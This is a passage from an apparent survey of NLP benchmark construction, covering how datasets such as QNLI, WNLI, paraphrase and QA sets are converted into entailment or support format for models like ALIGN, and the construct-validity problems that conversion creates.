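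As a test, the pruned set clearly leaks less through the six features, but it may leak a lot through others. SNLI has an AUC of only 0.591 in this audit, although a hypothesis-only model can label about 70 percent of its items correctly. The pruned set's 0.528 is probably also a little too low, because the researchers used the same measure to choose the pairs. They do not present the set as free of leakage.

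Some of the removed pairs may belong in the test, because the correct reply to a misconception is often that nothing happens or that the belief is false. The pruned set keeps 1 of 10 pairs on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but all 11 on questions that depend on the speaker's location. Namjoo and colleagues call the pruning broad because every category keeps at least one pair, but a test with so few superstitions covers a different mix of falsehoods. Bowman and Dahl raise a similar objection to selecting items based on what a model gets wrong.

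Pruning also makes the test less precise. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Bowman and Dahl ask that a benchmark be large enough to detect any important difference between models, which becomes harder as models improve. Detecting a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80 to 81.

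Fourteen models ranked in much the same order on the pruned test as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full test. This shows that pruning did little damage to the ranking, but it cannot show that pruning improved it, because the full test is the one that needed repair. Showing an improvement would require evidence from outside TruthfulQA, for example that scores on the 476 pairs predict models' truthfulness on new questions better than scores on all 790 do.

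## Converting datasets into one common format

Converting a dataset, unlike deleting, adding or reweighting items, changes what its labels mean. A label that was correct in the original can therefore become wrong even though no annotator made a mistake.

A conversion has up to four steps:

1. Choose a target relation, such as "the first text entails the second".
2. Rewrite the inputs to suit it, usually as two texts.
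3. Remap the labels, for example from "correct answer" to "entailed".
4. Manufacture negative examples if the original dataset records only correct answers.

*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) explains why researchers convert datasets into a common format. Conversion produces hundreds of thousands of items at little cost, and it avoids asking people to write hypotheses for a given label, which introduced many of SNLI's artefacts. Researchers also know what kind of reasoning each converted item tests, whereas SNLI's workers could write any hypothesis that fitted the label.

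### QNLI: from finding an answer to judging a sentence

In QNLI, which Wang and colleagues made from SQuAD, a model has to predict whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. This is easier than SQuAD in that the model no longer has to find the exact words of the answer. But it is also harder, because the answer may be missing from the sentence, and because the conversion dropped pairs with little word overlap, which makes overlap a less reliable guide to the right sentence.

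The first release of QNLI had an artefact that let a model solve an easier task than the one intended, and Wang and colleagues had to replace that release. Entrants to GLUE's leaderboard also found a way to make the task easier. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes comparing the candidate sentences for a question with one another and labelling only the best one "entailment". *FreeLB* (2019), which presents a training method, used the same approach, matching up the items that share a question.

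A system that ranks candidate sentences for "What causes precipitation to fall?" only has to pick the most promising one, without deciding whether it contains the answer. Chandak and colleagues describe this difference between choosing an answer and checking one. RoBERTa scored 94.7 percent on the development data when it judged each question-sentence pair separately, and 98.9 percent on the test data with ranking. The test score came from several models combined, so ranking may explain only part of the gap, but RoBERTa's developers wrote that ranking "significantly simplifies the task".

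### WNLI: from a choice to two separate judgements

WNLI is converted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large". In the original test, a model chooses whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase, and the answer switches if "large" becomes "small". In WNLI, the whole sentence is the premise, and the hypothesis is the part containing the pronoun, with one candidate replacing the pronoun, as in "The trophy was too large". The hypothesis is entailed if the candidate is correct.

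In the original Winograd task, a model answers correctly if it even slightly prefers the trophy to the other candidate. In WNLI, a model judges each hypothesis separately, so it can accept both candidates or neither. This is one reason Wang and colleagues warn that scores on the two versions do not systematically correspond.

The conversion also made the development data misleading. Winograd sentences come in near-identical pairs, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Both produce the hypothesis "Jim was so upset", which follows only from the first. If one sentence is in the training data and the other is in the development data, a model that has memorised the hypothesis with its label will get the development item wrong. According to *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), researchers now customarily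 leave WNLI out of their GLUE results for this reason.

Always answering "not entailed" scores 65.1 percent on WNLI's test set, and no model had beaten that baseline before 2019, although people scored 95.9 percent. Kocijan and colleagues beat it by converting the test items back into pronoun problems. They located each hypothesis within its premise to find the pronoun, then hid it and had BERT compare how well each noun in the sentence filled the gap. With no further training, BERT scored 65.8 percent, barely above the baseline, so the old format was not the only obstacle. Training it on other pronoun sentences raised the score to 74.7 percent.

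Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) made a more controlled comparison in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*. They took a later yes/no version of the Winograd sentences and changed only how the model received the task and learned from it. In one format, the model judged whether the pronoun referred to one marked noun, and in another it compared several nouns as replacements for the pronoun. Switching to the second format raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. Comparing the candidates without the other changes added 2 to 6 points, but brought no clear benefit on WinoGrande, a larger pronoun test.

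Liu and colleagues regard gains of this kind as irrelevant to the purpose of the test, since the model's ability to reason has hardly changed. RoBERTa's score of 89.0 percent on WNLI also does not show how well it handles the converted pairs, because its developers found the inference format "challenging to work with" and used a version that marks the pronoun and the noun.

### Thirteen datasets turned into inference

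The collection by Poliak and colleagues applies conversion much more widely, turning 13 datasets from seven tasks into about 570,000 inference pairs, mostly with simple templates. For a dataset that records whether events happened, the original sentence is the premise, and the hypotheses are "The [event] happened" and "The [event] did not happen". For a film review, the premise is that a named person said the words of the review, and the hypothesis is that the person liked the film.

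A template can change what "entailed" means. In one converted pair, the premise is "Kim heard masks have no face value" and the hypothesis is "Kim heard a pun". The label depends on the wording of the premise rather than the claim about masks, so a paraphrase that lost the double meaning of "face value" would no longer entail the hypothesis.

Remapping labels can also discard distinctions. For pairs about relationships, such as who was born where, annotators used a five-point scale to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. Only the top rating counts as entailed, so a hypothesis rated 4 gets the same label as one rated 1.

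The largest part of the collection comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding names and sorting them into categories such as person or location. Each hypothesis states the category of a name, for example "Hong Kong is a location". For a negative example, the program substitutes a wrong category, drawn according to how often the name has each category in the data. The researchers chose this method to avoid adding new regularities.

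A model given only these hypotheses scored 91.5 percent, against a majority baseline of 50 percent. Adding the premise raised the score to 92.5 percent, removing only about one error in eight. The researchers point to names like Hong Kong, which occurs 130 times in the training data and is always a location. A model that has learned this can accept the hypothesis that Hong Kong is a location, and reject any other category, without reading the premise.

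Most names already belonged to one category before the conversion, but a system doing the original task also has to find the names in running text. The converted hypothesis supplies the name and suggests a category, so the converted task largely tests whether the model knows the name. To test whether a model uses context, a dataset would need more names like "Washington", which can be a person or a place.

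The same method worked much better for reviews. The hypothesis contains only a random name, one of three kinds of item, and either "liked" or "did not like". It therefore reveals nothing about the label if positive and negative reviews are equally common. After training on the whole collection and then on the reviews, the hypothesis-only model scored 46.8 percent and the full model 81.0 percent. A low hypothesis-only score depends on the balance of the original data as well as on the template.

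### Questions, answers and prompts

Question answering needs more rewriting, because a question and a short answer do not make a statement. SciTail turned each question and answer into an assertion, which for the SQuAD example would be "Gravity causes precipitation to fall". *CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022), a benchmark of 36 datasets in inference format, used a simpler rule for answers that are phrases. It added the question to the premise and used the answer alone as the hypothesis, which here would be "gravity". A reader has to supply the missing statement to make sense of the label "entailed".

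When a dataset has free-form answers, a correct answer can only produce an entailed hypothesis, so the converter has to make the non-entailed ones. Doing this carelessly leaves new artefacts, such as the ungrammatical word replacements that Poliak and colleagues found in FN+.

Chen and Gao report low scores from partial-input baselines on their converted data and take this as evidence of high quality. They also found that, for some of the skills tested, models may rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. Low scores on every skill would still not show that the labels are correct, because a hypothesis-only model would do no better than chance if the conversion attached labels at random.

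Instruction tuning trains language models to follow written instructions, and collections for it use prompt templates to convert datasets. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces several templates from the FLAN collection. The question in the SNLI template is whether the premise means that the hypothesis is true, while the question in the PAWS template is whether two sentences mean the same thing. The datasets share an input format, but each prompt still specifies which relation the model should judge.

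### ALIGN's single relation

Zha and colleagues' model, ALIGN, has no such prompt. It receives two texts and judges one relation, which is whether the first text supports all the information in the second. Zha and colleagues call this "text alignment", but "support relation" is a clearer name because "alignment" also refers to making AI systems follow human intentions.

In their example, the first text is "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby." It supports "I have been in the US". Making that inference requires knowing that Kentucky is in the US, so the definition evidently allows some background knowledge. The text does not support "Kentucky has the best fried chicken", because it contains no information about fried chicken.

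In their third example, they say that the first text contradicts "I have been in Europe", but a person can have been in both places. The pair is a contradiction only under a convention like SNLI's, where both texts describe the same situation. On a strict reading, it is neutral. The first text doesn't support the second on either reading, so the choice of reading matters only if the labels distinguish contradiction from neutrality.

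The relation has a direction. "I have been in the US" does not support "I have been in Kentucky", because the speaker might have visited only Ohio.

ALIGN is a version of RoBERTa with three output layers, each trained on a different form of label:

- The binary output gives probabilities for "aligned" and "not aligned".
- The three-way output gives probabilities for "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral".
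- The regression output gives a single score from 0 to 1.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors of the three outputs:

total loss = three-way loss / ln 3 + binary loss / ln 2 + regression loss

The divisors put three-label and two-label classification on the same scale. A model that gives three labels equal probability has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, and one that gives two labels equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing the first loss by ln 3 and the second by ln 2 gives 1 in both cases.

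### How each task becomes a pair of texts

The training data contain 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets. Zha and colleagues used at most the first 500,000 examples from each dataset to save computing time. With this limit applied to the sizes they list, the datasets in the table total about 5.6 million examples, slightly fewer than they report.

| Original task | Datasets | Items (thousands) | First text | Second text | Becomes "aligned" |
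|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4 | 1,560 | premise | hypothesis | entailed hypothesis |
| Fact verification | 2 | 580 | evidence | claim | supported claim |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 1,380 | one text | the other text | paraphrase |
| Similarity | 2 | 10 | one sentence | the other sentence | (score only) |
| Question answering | 13 | 1,420 | passage | question plus an answer | correct answer |
| Search | 1 | 500 | document | query | relevant document |
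| Summarisation | 1 | 160 | article | summary | genuine or extracted summary |
| Pronouns | 1 | 4 | text with a pronoun | same text with a name instead | correct name |

Inference and fact-verification datasets already have labels for whether one text supports another, but they supply less than two fifths of the items. The pronoun data also fit the definition well, because a text supports a copy of itself in which the right name replaces a pronoun.

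For question answering, the second text is the question followed by a candidate answer, such as "What causes precipitation to fall? gravity". A RACE question with four options becomes four pairs, one aligned and three not. As with WNLI, each training input contains only one candidate.

The datasets are also unevenly divided among the outputs. SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and the two fact-verification sets train the three-way output. The binary output is trained on paraphrase, question-answering, search, summary and pronoun datasets, and on only one inference dataset, DocNLI, which supplies about an eighth of its training items. Both outputs share an underlying network and give a probability for "aligned", but that label may mean different things in each.

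### Wrong answers and edited texts

Some of the datasets had no negative examples, so Zha and colleagues generated them. For question-answering data without wrong options, they deleted the correct answer from the passage and had another model answer the question from the remaining text. They then paired the new answer with the question and labelled the result "not aligned".

This works if the new answer is wrong, but deleting one phrase does not guarantee that. Suppose a passage says that negotiators signed a treaty in Paris and later calls the city "the French capital". If the program deletes "Paris", the model may answer "the French capital". The original passage supports this answer, yet the conversion would label it "not aligned".

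For summaries and for sentences from Wikipedia, the researchers hid a random quarter of the tokens in the second text and had a small language model fill the gaps. In a sentence of 20 tokens, this changes up to five. If the language model replaces "1998" with "2003", the sentence is no longer supported. If it replaces "big" with "large", or puts back the original words, the sentence is still supported and the negative label is wrong. When the replacements are clumsy, the label may be right, but a model can recognise it from the awkward wording, as in FN+.

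Programs also helped produce the positive examples for the same data. Back-translation, which PAWS also used, produced paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences, and a summarising program picked sentences from WikiHow articles to add to the human summaries. Sentences copied from an article are bound to be supported by it, while a human summary might include something the article does not say.

### Paraphrases and dropped details

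Two texts are strict paraphrases only if each supports everything in the other, so the label "paraphrase" can safely be converted to "aligned". But "not a paraphrase" means only that support fails in at least one direction, which may not be the direction ALIGN is supposed to judge.

Suppose the first text is "Maria bought a red bicycle in Leeds on Friday" and the second is "Maria bought a bicycle". The first text supports everything in the second, so the pair is aligned by ALIGN's definition. But the texts are not paraphrases, because the second leaves out the colour, the place and the day, so the converted label is "not aligned".

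Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 60,000 of them non-paraphrases. In 6,000 of the non-paraphrases, the only difference is that one text omits a detail, and in half of these pairs the shorter text comes second. The conversion then creates 3,000 false "not aligned" labels. They make up just 3 percent of the dataset, but they include every non-paraphrase in which the second text simply omits something. A model could learn from them to treat omission as lack of support, which would be a serious fault in a model that checks summaries.

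The number of wrong "not aligned" labels in ALIGN's data is unknown, and it probably differs greatly between datasets. The word swaps in PAWS usually change who did what, so "not aligned" is often right for those pairs. Quora's pairs are harder to assess because both texts are questions.

Looser standards of paraphrase can also make positive labels wrong. MRPC's judges accepted two sentences as equivalent although only one called Charles O. Prince a "longtime confidant". If that sentence comes second, the first does not fully support it. Zha and colleagues did not train ALIGN on MRPC, but they used MRPC as a test.

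They noticed the conflict themselves when adding paraphrase and fact-verification data made an early version slightly worse at judging factual consistency. They suspected that the cause was the paraphrase data, in which a pair should contain "exactly the same information".

### Queries, quiz answers and similarity scores

A search query is not a claim, so the definition does not cover when a document supports a query. Zha and colleagues label a query and a relevant document "aligned", reasoning that the document contains information related to the query, so the label means "relevant" for these pairs.

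Suppose someone searches for "health benefits of copper bracelets", and a document reports that trials found none. The document answers the query, so the pair counts as aligned. But if a user gave ALIGN the same document with the statement "Copper bracelets have health benefits", the correct answer would be "not aligned". The query and the statement share most of their words, and the query data could teach the model to accept both. In the code that Zha and colleagues released, the scoring function's two inputs are named "contexts" and "claims", although many training examples had a query or question in place of a claim.

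An exam question often asks only for the best of the options, so the correct answer may not follow from the passage and the question. Zha and colleagues assume that it does, and that a wrong answer either contradicts the passage or lacks support. Suppose a passage describes a girl who walks ten miles to school every day and never misses a lesson, and the question asks which word describes her best: "lazy", "determined", "wealthy" or "forgetful". "Determined" is clearly the intended answer, but the passage only makes it plausible, since her parents may force her to go.

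After conversion, "determined" is labelled "aligned", and the other options, which made it the best answer, are in separate items. If the quiz had offered "obedient" instead, an examiner might have accepted that word for the same passage. Whether a passage supports an answer should not depend on the other options.

Similarity scores also fit the definition poorly, because they measure closeness of meaning and have no direction. "The man is awake" and "The man is not awake" are close in topic and wording, but neither supports the other. These scores have their own output and make up only about 10,000 items, so they probably matter less than the paraphrase and search data.

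### "All the information" in a long text

How ALIGN handles long texts departs from the definition as well. RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at once. For longer inputs, Zha and colleagues divide the first text into chunks and the second into sentences. They score every sentence against every chunk, keep each sentence's best score, and average these scores. (Their printed formula takes the highest sentence score instead, but their explanation and experiments describe an average.)

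Suppose a summary has ten sentences. Nine score 0.98, and an invented one scores 0.02. The average is

(9 × 0.98 + 0.02) / 10 = 0.884

The definition requires support for all the information, so this summary should fail. Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would give 0.02. Zha and colleagues tried this, but the average generally agreed better with human ratings, perhaps because one mistaken low score affects it less. The average may be the better measure of overall quality, but it does not test whether everything in the summary is supported.

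The method also assumes that each sentence makes sense alone, but a model that scores "She resigned the next day" by itself cannot tell who resigned or when. The researchers acknowledge that splitting closely connected sentences can lose information.

### The assumption behind the training data

Zha and colleagues list the conversion among their limitations. They trained ALIGN on the assumption that the converted datasets "accurately reflect our definition of alignment", and they add that the datasets could contain biases that the model then learns. Either problem can occur without the other. A paraphrase dataset with no artefacts would still produce a false label for Maria's bicycle. SNLI's labels fit the support relation well, although its hypotheses are full of artefacts.

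They also concede that the generated examples probably differ from real text. They say these examples improved performance, although in one of their comparisons the average score was slightly higher without them. In their ethics statement, they warn that ALIGN can mistake correct statements for incorrect ones and vice versa, and they advise caution in using it for anything other than language-processing research.

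## Whether a converted dataset measures the intended concept

Zha and colleagues assumed that their converted datasets reflect the support relation. This is an assumption about construct validity. A construct is a concept, such as reading ability, that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory justify interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

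Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a researcher can define a task by describing it or by supplying a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. Converting a dataset keeps its input-output pairs but changes the description of the task. Evidence that Quora's labels identify duplicate questions therefore does not yet show that they identify support.

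### Four kinds of evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Four of them bear directly on converted data:

| Kind of validity | What the evidence should show | Example for the support relation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover all the important aspects of the concept | Some pairs depend on a number, some on a negation, some on an omitted detail |
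| Convergent | Scores agree with scores on other tests of the same or a related concept | Models that do well on one support test do well on another |
| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow a different concept | Two texts on the same topic do not get a high score just for that |
| Criterion | Scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test | Summaries with low scores contain errors that readers find |

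A large dataset can still lack content validity. Raji and colleagues describe the tasks in collections such as GLUE as "samples of convenience", which researchers chose because the data were available, not because they followed from a theory of language understanding. Zha and colleagues assembled ALIGN's training data in a similar way, by gathering existing datasets that seemed to fit their definition. Those nearly six million examples could still leave out, or barely cover, some of the ways one text can fail to support another.

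### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Researchers also disagree about what this evidence has to establish. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology and defends the oldest, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. For example, psychologists expect reasoning scores to rise with working memory and to be unrelated to emotional intelligence, so a reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit this pattern.

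For a converted dataset, a researcher would have to write down the expected relations before looking at any scores. The support relation is a favourable case, because one of its relations is a matter of logic:

A and B are paraphrases = A supports B, and B supports A

A researcher could test whether ALIGN judges support by running it on each paraphrase pair in both orders and keeping the lower score. If it does judge support, the lower score should predict the paraphrase label better than the score from one order does. For example, the score should be high when "Maria bought a red bicycle in Leeds on Friday" comes first and "Maria bought a bicycle" second, and low when the order is reversed. If it is low in both orders, the model has probably learned to recognise paraphrases instead.

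Denny Borsboom, a critic of this account, objects that "correlations are not enough", however large. When the scores conflict with the network, a researcher also has to decide which is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine-learning researchers have only begun to validate their tests.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane moved the question from the test to its use. On their account, a test is valid for a purpose if a sound argument leads from the scores to the conclusions that someone draws from them. Sugawara and Tsugita break the argument for a language test into six steps and illustrate them with SQuAD:

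1. *Domain definition.* The items call for the skills that matter. SQuAD's creators checked the type of reasoning in 100 questions, but their categories did not include reasoning about time or causes.
2. *Evaluation.* The scoring reflects those skills. SQuAD's word-overlap score gives one number for all of them.
3. *Generalisation.* Similar items would give similar scores. Systems trained for SQuAD did much worse on newspaper articles and product reviews.
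4. *Explanation.* The intended ability accounts for the scores. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences count against this.
5. *Extrapolation.* The scores agree with results on related tasks.
6. *Utilisation.* The scores are useful for decisions and do no harm.

Converting a dataset breaks this chain at the fourth step, because evidence that the old ability explained the scores does not show that the new one does. The argument also has to be made again for each use. For instance, Zha and colleagues used ALIGN to catch questions that cannot be answered from a passage. GPT-3.5 answered each question, and the system rejected the answer if ALIGN's score fell below a threshold they had chosen on a version of SQuAD. On the ACE-whQA dataset, this raised the share of exactly correct responses from 68.0 to 79.0 percent.

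On questions from Google searches, the same procedure lowered the share from 58.4 to 56.2 percent, although ALIGN separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than GPT-3.5 did alone. Choosing the threshold on the new data raised the share to 63.5 percent. ALIGN's ranking was useful on both datasets, but the same score evidently indicated different amounts of support on each.

Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives little help in working out what a construct is. Someone could argue carefully for using ALIGN to filter answers without settling whether "aligned" means supported, relevant or similar.

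Borsboom argues that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and because studies of models' internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

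This objection is weaker when the question is about a dataset's labels, because whether one text supports another depends on the texts and some agreed conventions for reading them, not on a hidden attribute of a model. Under the causal account, the labels measure support only if annotators chose them based on whether one text supported the other. Quora's annotators instead judged whether two questions had the same intent, and annotators of search data judged whether a document was relevant. These labels may agree with the support relation most of the time, but when the criteria differ, the labels will follow the one the annotators used.

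### Right label by the wrong route, wrong label for the concept

An annotation artefact and a construct mismatch are different failures. With an artefact, the label is right, but a model can reach it without the understanding the question is meant to test. Sugawara and colleagues give an example from a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower and ends up in a forest. The question is where she wandered after escaping. Answering it should require understanding who "she" is and which event was the escape, but a reader can just look for a place.

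With a mismatch, as in the bicycle pair, the label is wrong for the new concept, however carefully the original annotators worked.

Two invented datasets show how these problems affect scores differently. Each has 100 pairs, half of them labelled "aligned". In one, every label is correct, but a single word in the second text predicts the label in 90 pairs, and none of the supported texts is a full paraphrase. In the other, no word predicts the label, but the labels come from a paraphrase dataset, and in 10 of the pairs labelled "not aligned" the second text only leaves something out.

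| What the model does | Score with the artefact only | Score with the mismatch only |
|---|---|---|
| Judges support perfectly | 100 | 90 |
| Follows the telltale word | 90 | 50 |
| Judges paraphrase perfectly | 50 | 100 |

An artefact lets a model without the skill score nearly as well as a model that has it. A mismatch between the concept a dataset measures and the intended one is worse in one respect, because a model with the wrong concept gets the highest score. Continuing to train a model on such data and selecting the version with the best score will move it away from the support relation.

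The two problems also require different checks. A hypothesis-only baseline would expose the telltale word, but it would score 50 percent on the mismatched dataset and so miss the mismatch. Asking people to relabel a sample according to the new definition would reveal the mismatch but not the telltale word. Balancing or filtering the data does not correct a label that has the wrong meaning.

### From three paraphrase datasets to a fourth

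ALIGN's paraphrase results are a test of convergent validity. The larger version scored 92.6 percent on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 93.8 percent on the Quora part and 91.3 percent on Quora's original pairs, after training on other items from all three. On MRPC, a news dataset that was not in its training data, it scored 67.9 percent, and the smaller version scored 66.0 percent. Always answering "paraphrase" on MRPC would score 66.5 percent, according to Zhang, Bai and colleagues.

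If the four datasets measured one concept and ALIGN had learned it, a drop of about 25 points would be very surprising. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of a general ability. They come from test items made the same way as the training items, and two of the three datasets use questions from the same website.

But the low score does not show that ALIGN fails to recognise support, because MRPC's judges accepted pairs in which one sentence had a detail that the other lacked. A model that applied the definition of support strictly would lose marks by rejecting many of these pairs.

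Results from a second model suggest that this matters. Zha and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa trained only on inference data, and it scored 42.3 percent on MRPC, far below the majority baseline. To score that low, it must have rejected between 36 percent of the paraphrases (if it wrongly accepted every non-paraphrase) and 87 percent (if it labelled every non-paraphrase correctly). Some of these rejections may be correct judgements that one sentence does not fully support the other.

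ALIGN's higher score might then mean that its paraphrase training taught it a looser standard, closer to that of MRPC's judges. It might also mean that ALIGN accepts most pairs with similar wording, or that its cut-off between "aligned" and "not aligned" is in the wrong place for news sentences. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Scoring the pairs in both orders would help, as would relabelling a few hundred MRPC pairs for support.

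### The case for training on many tasks

ALIGN's strongest results are on factual consistency, which means that a summary or other generated text agrees with its source. These results provide criterion evidence because factual consistency is close to the support relation and people have rated the texts. Zha and colleagues trained the smaller model several times, adding converted tasks in stages, and tested each version on three groups of datasets.

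The figures for SummaC and TRUE, two collections of such datasets, are AUCs in percent, where guessing gives 50. The figures for the remaining datasets are correlations between ALIGN's scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100, where guessing gives 0.

| Training data | SummaC | TRUE | Correlation with ratings | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 78.1 | 77.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 |
| + fact verification and paraphrase | 74.9 | 80.3 | 27.6 | 46.2 |
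| + pronouns, summaries, search and similarity | 84.2 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 54.6 |
| + question answering | 85.9 | 85.3 | 45.3 | 58.3 |

The overall average is hard to interpret because it mixes AUCs with correlations and counts the last group of datasets three times, once for each of three ways of calculating a correlation. The direction of the changes therefore matters more than their exact size.

Adding fact-verification and paraphrase data lowered the average by 3.4 points. This understates the harm, because TRUE was the only group that improved, and three of its eleven datasets (PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC) were also in the new training data. Zha and colleagues suspected that the paraphrase data were to blame, which is plausible because fact-verification labels fit the definition well and paraphrase labels do not. But they added both kinds of data at once, so the experiment cannot show which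 was responsible.

Training on the full mixture raised the average from 49.6 to 58.3 and improved results on every group of datasets, including SummaC, whose six datasets were all absent from the training data. This is the best evidence for conversion. The mixture as a whole was useful for learning the support relation, even though some of its labels fit that relation only loosely. Other examples may have corrected for the paraphrase labels, much as a few counterexamples in MNLI helped models with HANS.

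The gain could still have other causes, since the full mixture contains nearly four times as many examples as the inference data alone, and more varied text. Agreement with human ratings is also uneven. For the larger ALIGN model, the correlation was 0.76 on one set of news summaries and 0.29 on another.

### The same data without conversion

Comparison with a model trained on unconverted data helps separate the effect of conversion from the effect of the extra data. Zha and colleagues trained a second model on the same datasets in their original form, with a separate output layer for each dataset instead of a shared "aligned" label. On 19 of the datasets used in training, this model averaged 80.8 points and the smaller ALIGN model averaged 80.5.

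On nine unseen datasets, ALIGN averaged 70.6 points. The unconverted model has no output layer for an unseen dataset, so the researchers tried every plausible one, and these averaged 67.8. ALIGN's lead comes entirely from one inference dataset, SE14T1, on which it scored 90.7 and the unconverted model scored 57.9. On the other eight, ALIGN averaged 68.0 and the unconverted model 69.0. On MRPC, even the worst output layer scored 68.2 percent, higher than ALIGN's 66.0.

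Conversion therefore made little difference to accuracy on most of these tests. Its clearer benefit is convenience, because a user gets one score with one name and does not have to choose among output layers. The single name also causes the validity problem, because it implies that the score means the same thing wherever it is used. The comparison did not cover factual consistency, where a shared concept of support should help most.

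### Less data, more carefully chosen

If some of the converted labels are wrong, removing them should help. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) tried this on the training data of AlignScore, an earlier model by Zha's group that used the same definition of support and a similar mixture of datasets.

They dropped four datasets that had brought no improvement, including the search data and the WikiHow summaries. They kept only passages of fewer than 512 tokens, because cutting a longer passage to fit the model can remove the sentence that supports the claim. They also found that many of the "wrong" answers generated for question-answering data were close or identical to the right answer, so they used a program to discard the ones that were too similar. This probably catches repeated answers better than different names for the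 same thing, such as "the French capital" for "Paris".

The sample taken from the cleaned data has at most 20,000 examples per dataset and 452,000 in total, compared with AlignScore's 4.7 million. The table gives average AUCs over three collections of factual-consistency tests. DeBERTa is a newer model of about the same size as RoBERTa.

| Base model | Training data | Average AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
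| RoBERTa | inference and fact verification only | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa (AlignScore) | 4.7 million converted examples | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | inference and fact verification only | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6 |
| DeBERTa | inference and fact verification, then cleaned examples | 86.0 |

RoBERTa scored slightly higher when trained on a tenth of the data than on all of it, so most of AlignScore's examples were unnecessary. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.9-point gain came from cleaning the data and how much from using less of it. Wang and colleagues also appear to have chosen how much data to use based on results on these same benchmarks, which would slightly favour their version.

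The DeBERTa results weaken the case for conversion. A ready-made DeBERTa model, trained only on data whose labels already fit the support relation, came within 1.1 points of AlignScore, while the gap for RoBERTa was 11.6 points. The benefit of converting paraphrase, search and quiz data seems to depend heavily on the base model, and a stronger model may need much less converted data. Converted data still added 3.9 points to the ready-made DeBERTa model's score.

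Better scores do not prove that the cleaned labels are right either. Wang and colleagues put all the data into three classes, which required new conversions. They relabelled most "not aligned" pairs as contradictions, including those from DocNLI, where a text can fail to follow from a document without contradicting it. For sentence pairs with a similarity score from 0 to 1, they counted 0.45 and above as "aligned" and anything below 0.3 as a contradiction. But unrelated sentences do not contradict each other, and moderately similar ones need not support each other. These choices did no visible harm, perhaps because the similarity data are a tiny part of the mixture and the final score uses only the probability of "aligned".

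The same researchers tested how the models respond to small changes. AlignScore gave 0.98 to the statement that the typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are "2,000 ft", which the source supports, but 0.02 when they removed the comma from the number. It still gave 0.97 to a statement about Napoleon's wife after they changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze". If the score measured support, removing the comma should not change it, though misspelling the name arguably should.

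On a larger set of altered names, AlignScore's AUC was 64.3 percent, and the DeBERTa model trained on the cleaned data did no better, at 64.0 percent. Training on about 20,000 examples with altered names and a similar number with altered numbers raised the AUC for names to 84.8 percent. The altered names in the training and test data came from the same procedure, in which a language model changed one or two letters of each name. The procedure labels every such change as unsupported, although many readers would take "Mari Louze" for a spelling mistake. The researchers therefore made a decision about the concept itself when they generated the data, namely that a misspelt name removes support.

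Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each way of constructing a "not enough information" item, and this would suit converted datasets too. A single figure for "aligned" doesn't show whether a model does well on claims and badly on altered names.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about which label is correct for a given concept, as the split votes in SNLI and PAWS show. The argument so far has relied on the assumption that each pair has one correct label. Sugawara and Tsugita, citing a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, advise test makers to plan for "inherent disagreements among humans" when designing the annotation.

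Some disagreement is carelessness, and a majority vote among more annotators will remove it. Other disagreement arises because annotators apply different standards, and there a vote cannot help. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators accept a paraphrase with a missing detail and 30 percent reject it. With five annotators per pair, the probability that the lenient label wins is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

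The gold labels for such pairs will be lenient 84 percent of the time and strict otherwise, depending on which annotators saw each pair. With 51 annotators, the labels would be lenient almost every time. They would be more consistent, but no closer to the strict standard. The dataset would reflect the construct that the majority used, with no record that a substantial minority used another.

Conversion makes this harder to notice because it usually keeps only the majority label. A pair that split the annotators three to two is then marked "aligned" or "not aligned" just as a unanimous pair would be. If the annotators split because a detail was missing, the discarded votes were the best available sign that the label might not fit the new definition.

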